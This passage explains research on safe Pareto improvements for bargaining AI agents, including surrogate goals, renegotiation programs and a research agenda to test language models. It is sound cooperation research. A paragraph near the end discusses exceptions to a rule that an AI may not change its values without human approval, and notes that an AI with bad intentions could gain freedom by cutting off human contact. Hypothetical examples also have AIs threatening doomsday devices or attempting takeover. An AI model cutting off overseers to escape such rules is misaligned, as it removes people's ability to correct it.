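Before B makes any threat, A could build a successor that also hates something harmless, such as purple cubes of a certain size. Baumann introduced this idea, called a surrogate goal. B can now threaten to make purple cubes, which would leave B only 4 worse off. If the successor gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would have to the threat against the factories, B expects 12.8, slightly more than before. When the successor refuses, B makes cubes and leaves the factories alone, so A's expected loss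 falls from 44 to 14.

The successor must yield as often as A would, because B would go back to threatening the factories if the successor yielded less often, and A would be easier to exploit if it yielded more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a policy concession-equivalent and adds that A could adopt it just for responding to threats, without changing its preferences in general. B's small saving compensates it for the risk that the successor does not really care about cubes.

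One party can sometimes make such a change alone. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two owners send robots to work on a project but disagree about which one. The first owner's robot is tempted to steal a shared resource, so the second owner's robot guards it, which slows both robots down. The first owner can forbid its robot to steal and instruct it to value each project as it would if it were stealing. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots still disagree about the project as much as before, but each owner's payoff is at least 1 higher in every outcome.

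The Center thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If A adopts one first, its successor decides what to demand, and because it really cares about the cubes, it has a reason to avoid provoking threats. If A sets its demands after arranging for threats to fall on something it does not care about, it has nothing to lose by demanding more.

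### Why an AI might still refuse

A rule that improves on every fixed set of strategies can still leave an AI worse off if the others change their strategies because of it. Suppose that without a simulation, fear of war would have led A to demand 0.52 and B 0.48, and they would have agreed. If a clash leads only to a simulated war, A can expect 0.6 from refusing and has no reason to accept less. B would then get 0.4 instead of 0.48, so it would do better to reject the rule.

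B could insist that A demand the same amount as it would if B had not joined. The Center calls this condition participation independence. B could check it by reading A's program. A program that demands 0.52 from everyone would pass, but one that demands 0.52 from rivals that stay out and 0.6 from those that join would fail. If A's program passes, joining leaves B in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would.

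Foreknowledge independence is a stricter condition. A must make the same demand it would have made had it known beforehand that B would not join. In the Center's example, an AI demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival joins, which satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the rival would stay out. It chose 60 because it expected a clash to do little damage. If the rival does stay out, this demand could start a real war that a demand for 50 would have avoided. An AI that satisfied foreknowledge independence would demand 50 in both cases.

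The Center considers the case for participation independence simple. It is less sure exactly why rivals should insist on foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, though some researchers in the field think it important. Foreknowledge independence does at least protect against the scheme backfiring, because an AI that meets it is no more likely to clash with rivals that refuse to take part.

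Neither condition controls what a rival does after opting out. The rival might take an AI's willingness to simulate wars as fear of real ones and press it harder. A program can offer the simulation only to rivals that join, so a rival that opts out gains nothing from the scheme itself. But the AI still has to believe that opting out will not make its rival more aggressive.

The parties might also prefer different schemes. If a clash leads to war, A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.3. A might propose replacing war with a lottery that gives A a 65 per cent chance of the prize, and B might propose one that gives A 55 per cent. Both lotteries are better than war for both sides, but if each AI insists on its own, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. They suggest that a party can accept whatever scheme the other proposes, as long as nothing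 safely improves on it. That party would still do better than in war, but if A knew that B would accept any such scheme, it could offer B a lottery with a 31 per cent chance, barely more than B expects from war.

More flexible tools can make it harder to agree on a scheme. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player, and checked how often a safe improvement existed and how much it gained. Letting the players pay each other made improvements considerably more common and larger than under earlier methods. But it also tended to make bargaining over which scheme to use harder, since payments let one player gain at the other's expense. Because the payoffs were random, the results show how often such schemes are possible, not whether AI systems would use them.

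### A floor that each AI prefers on its own

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would adopt such a scheme without first agreeing to. Each agent submits a program and maximises its expected payoff according to its own beliefs about the other's program. These beliefs can be wrong, so clashes can happen. An agent can turn any program into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it acts as the original program would have.
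2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done to each other.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have.

The main condition is that agents are certain nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that unless the two programs actually renegotiate, the other side will respond to a renegotiation program just as it would have to the original. An agent then loses nothing by adding the option, and it gains if the other side has added a matching one. If agents also prefer to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way, each will always choose some renegotiation program.

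To deal with the selection problem, each program can list many fallback outcomes it would accept, and the two programs choose one from the overlap. An example with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners, Alice and Bob, shows which outcomes an agent can safely list. Alice gets 3 from the first slot, Bob gets 3 from the second, and each gets 1 from either of the other two slots. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

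Alice's assistant can safely offer the third slot as a fallback. It gives Bob 1, the same as he would get by accepting Alice's favourite slot, so his assistant has no reason to provoke a clash to reach it. If the fallback gave Bob 2, his assistant would do better to refuse Alice's favourite slot and wait for the fallback. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers similarly ensures that the other side gains nothing by being unreasonable.

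By this reasoning, each agent can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling example. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this combination of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. They also show that agents do not always have a reason to go beyond it.

This floor does not help in the example where A wins with probability 0.6. Every division of the prize is efficient, including those that give one side nothing, so the floor is 0 for both sides, and war already gives them 0.5 and 0.3. If war cost each side 0.8, A would expect −0.2 and B −0.4, and the floor would raise both to 0. The result therefore protects agents from wars so destructive that both would rather surrender completely than fight. *Update for readers*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. To avoid milder conflicts, AIs would still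 have to choose the same scheme, such as a simulated war.

The model also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit them at the same time. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the last assumption may be unnecessary, but it has not yet checked this carefully.

The floor has a more immediate problem. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the paper's program offers its fallback to any partner that renegotiates, even one that has bargained harder because of the offer. Such a partner has little to lose. *Update for readers* concedes that this makes one step of the argument "pretty questionable" and proposes offering the fallback only to partners that do not respond this way, but without much confidence that the repair works. The Center thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not confirmed it formally.

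### Commitments that could rule the schemes out

The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though not with overwhelming probability. In its 2026 research agenda, it concentrates on two ways early decisions could prevent this. An early AI or its developers might make a crude commitment that leaves no room for a fallback, or they might remove a rival's reason to take part, for example by making high demands because they expect clashes to do little damage.

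A reasonable safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If developers forbade their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could no longer get that approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and it considers the added risk minimal. But an AI with bad intentions would then gain some freedom by cutting off contact, so the wording of the exception would matter.

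The agenda plans tests of whether current models make such mistakes. The researchers want to see whether a model:

- recommends commitments that would rule these schemes out, including when a user asks for them;
- fails to suggest a scheme where one would clearly help;
- misunderstands the definition after reading material that explains it, or reasons wrongly about why a rival would take part;
- is too confident about questions that experts still dispute, or commits without looking for alternatives when it has time to do so.

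They plan to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. Throughout, they plan to check whether giving a model good explanatory material improves its behaviour. They expect clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and they are unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

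The agenda describes current models as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these schemes, even with substantial context. This is an anecdotal impression from researchers who use the models in their own work. They say models already help with some tasks and the range could grow quickly, and they are building a benchmark to track their progress. If models improve at other bargaining skills first, they might learn to make firm demands before they understand how to limit the damage.

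### What the schemes do for a merger

The Center's agenda includes an example close to a merger, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands that half of the successor's values be its own, while B demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a renegotiation scheme, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using the device. Both are better off, but they have no joint successor and no agreed weights.

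A simulated war goes further, because it can settle who controls everything. If the winner then uses all the resources for its own goals, the result resembles choosing the successor's weights by lottery, and the gains from compromise are lost. In the earlier example with two ores, an AI that took all the ore could make 400 crates of its own product. The paperclip AI would therefore expect 240 crates from a simulated war and the thumbtack AI 160, compared with 300 each from a merged successor. The simulation spares the AIs the losses of a real war, but to gain the remaining 60 crates for the paperclip AI and 140 for the thumbtack AI, they must still agree on a division or a set of weights.

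Making failure less destructive also reduces the pressure to agree. An AI that might have accepted a low weight to avoid a real war may hold out for a higher one if the war would only be simulated, unless it sets its demand as though the war would be real.
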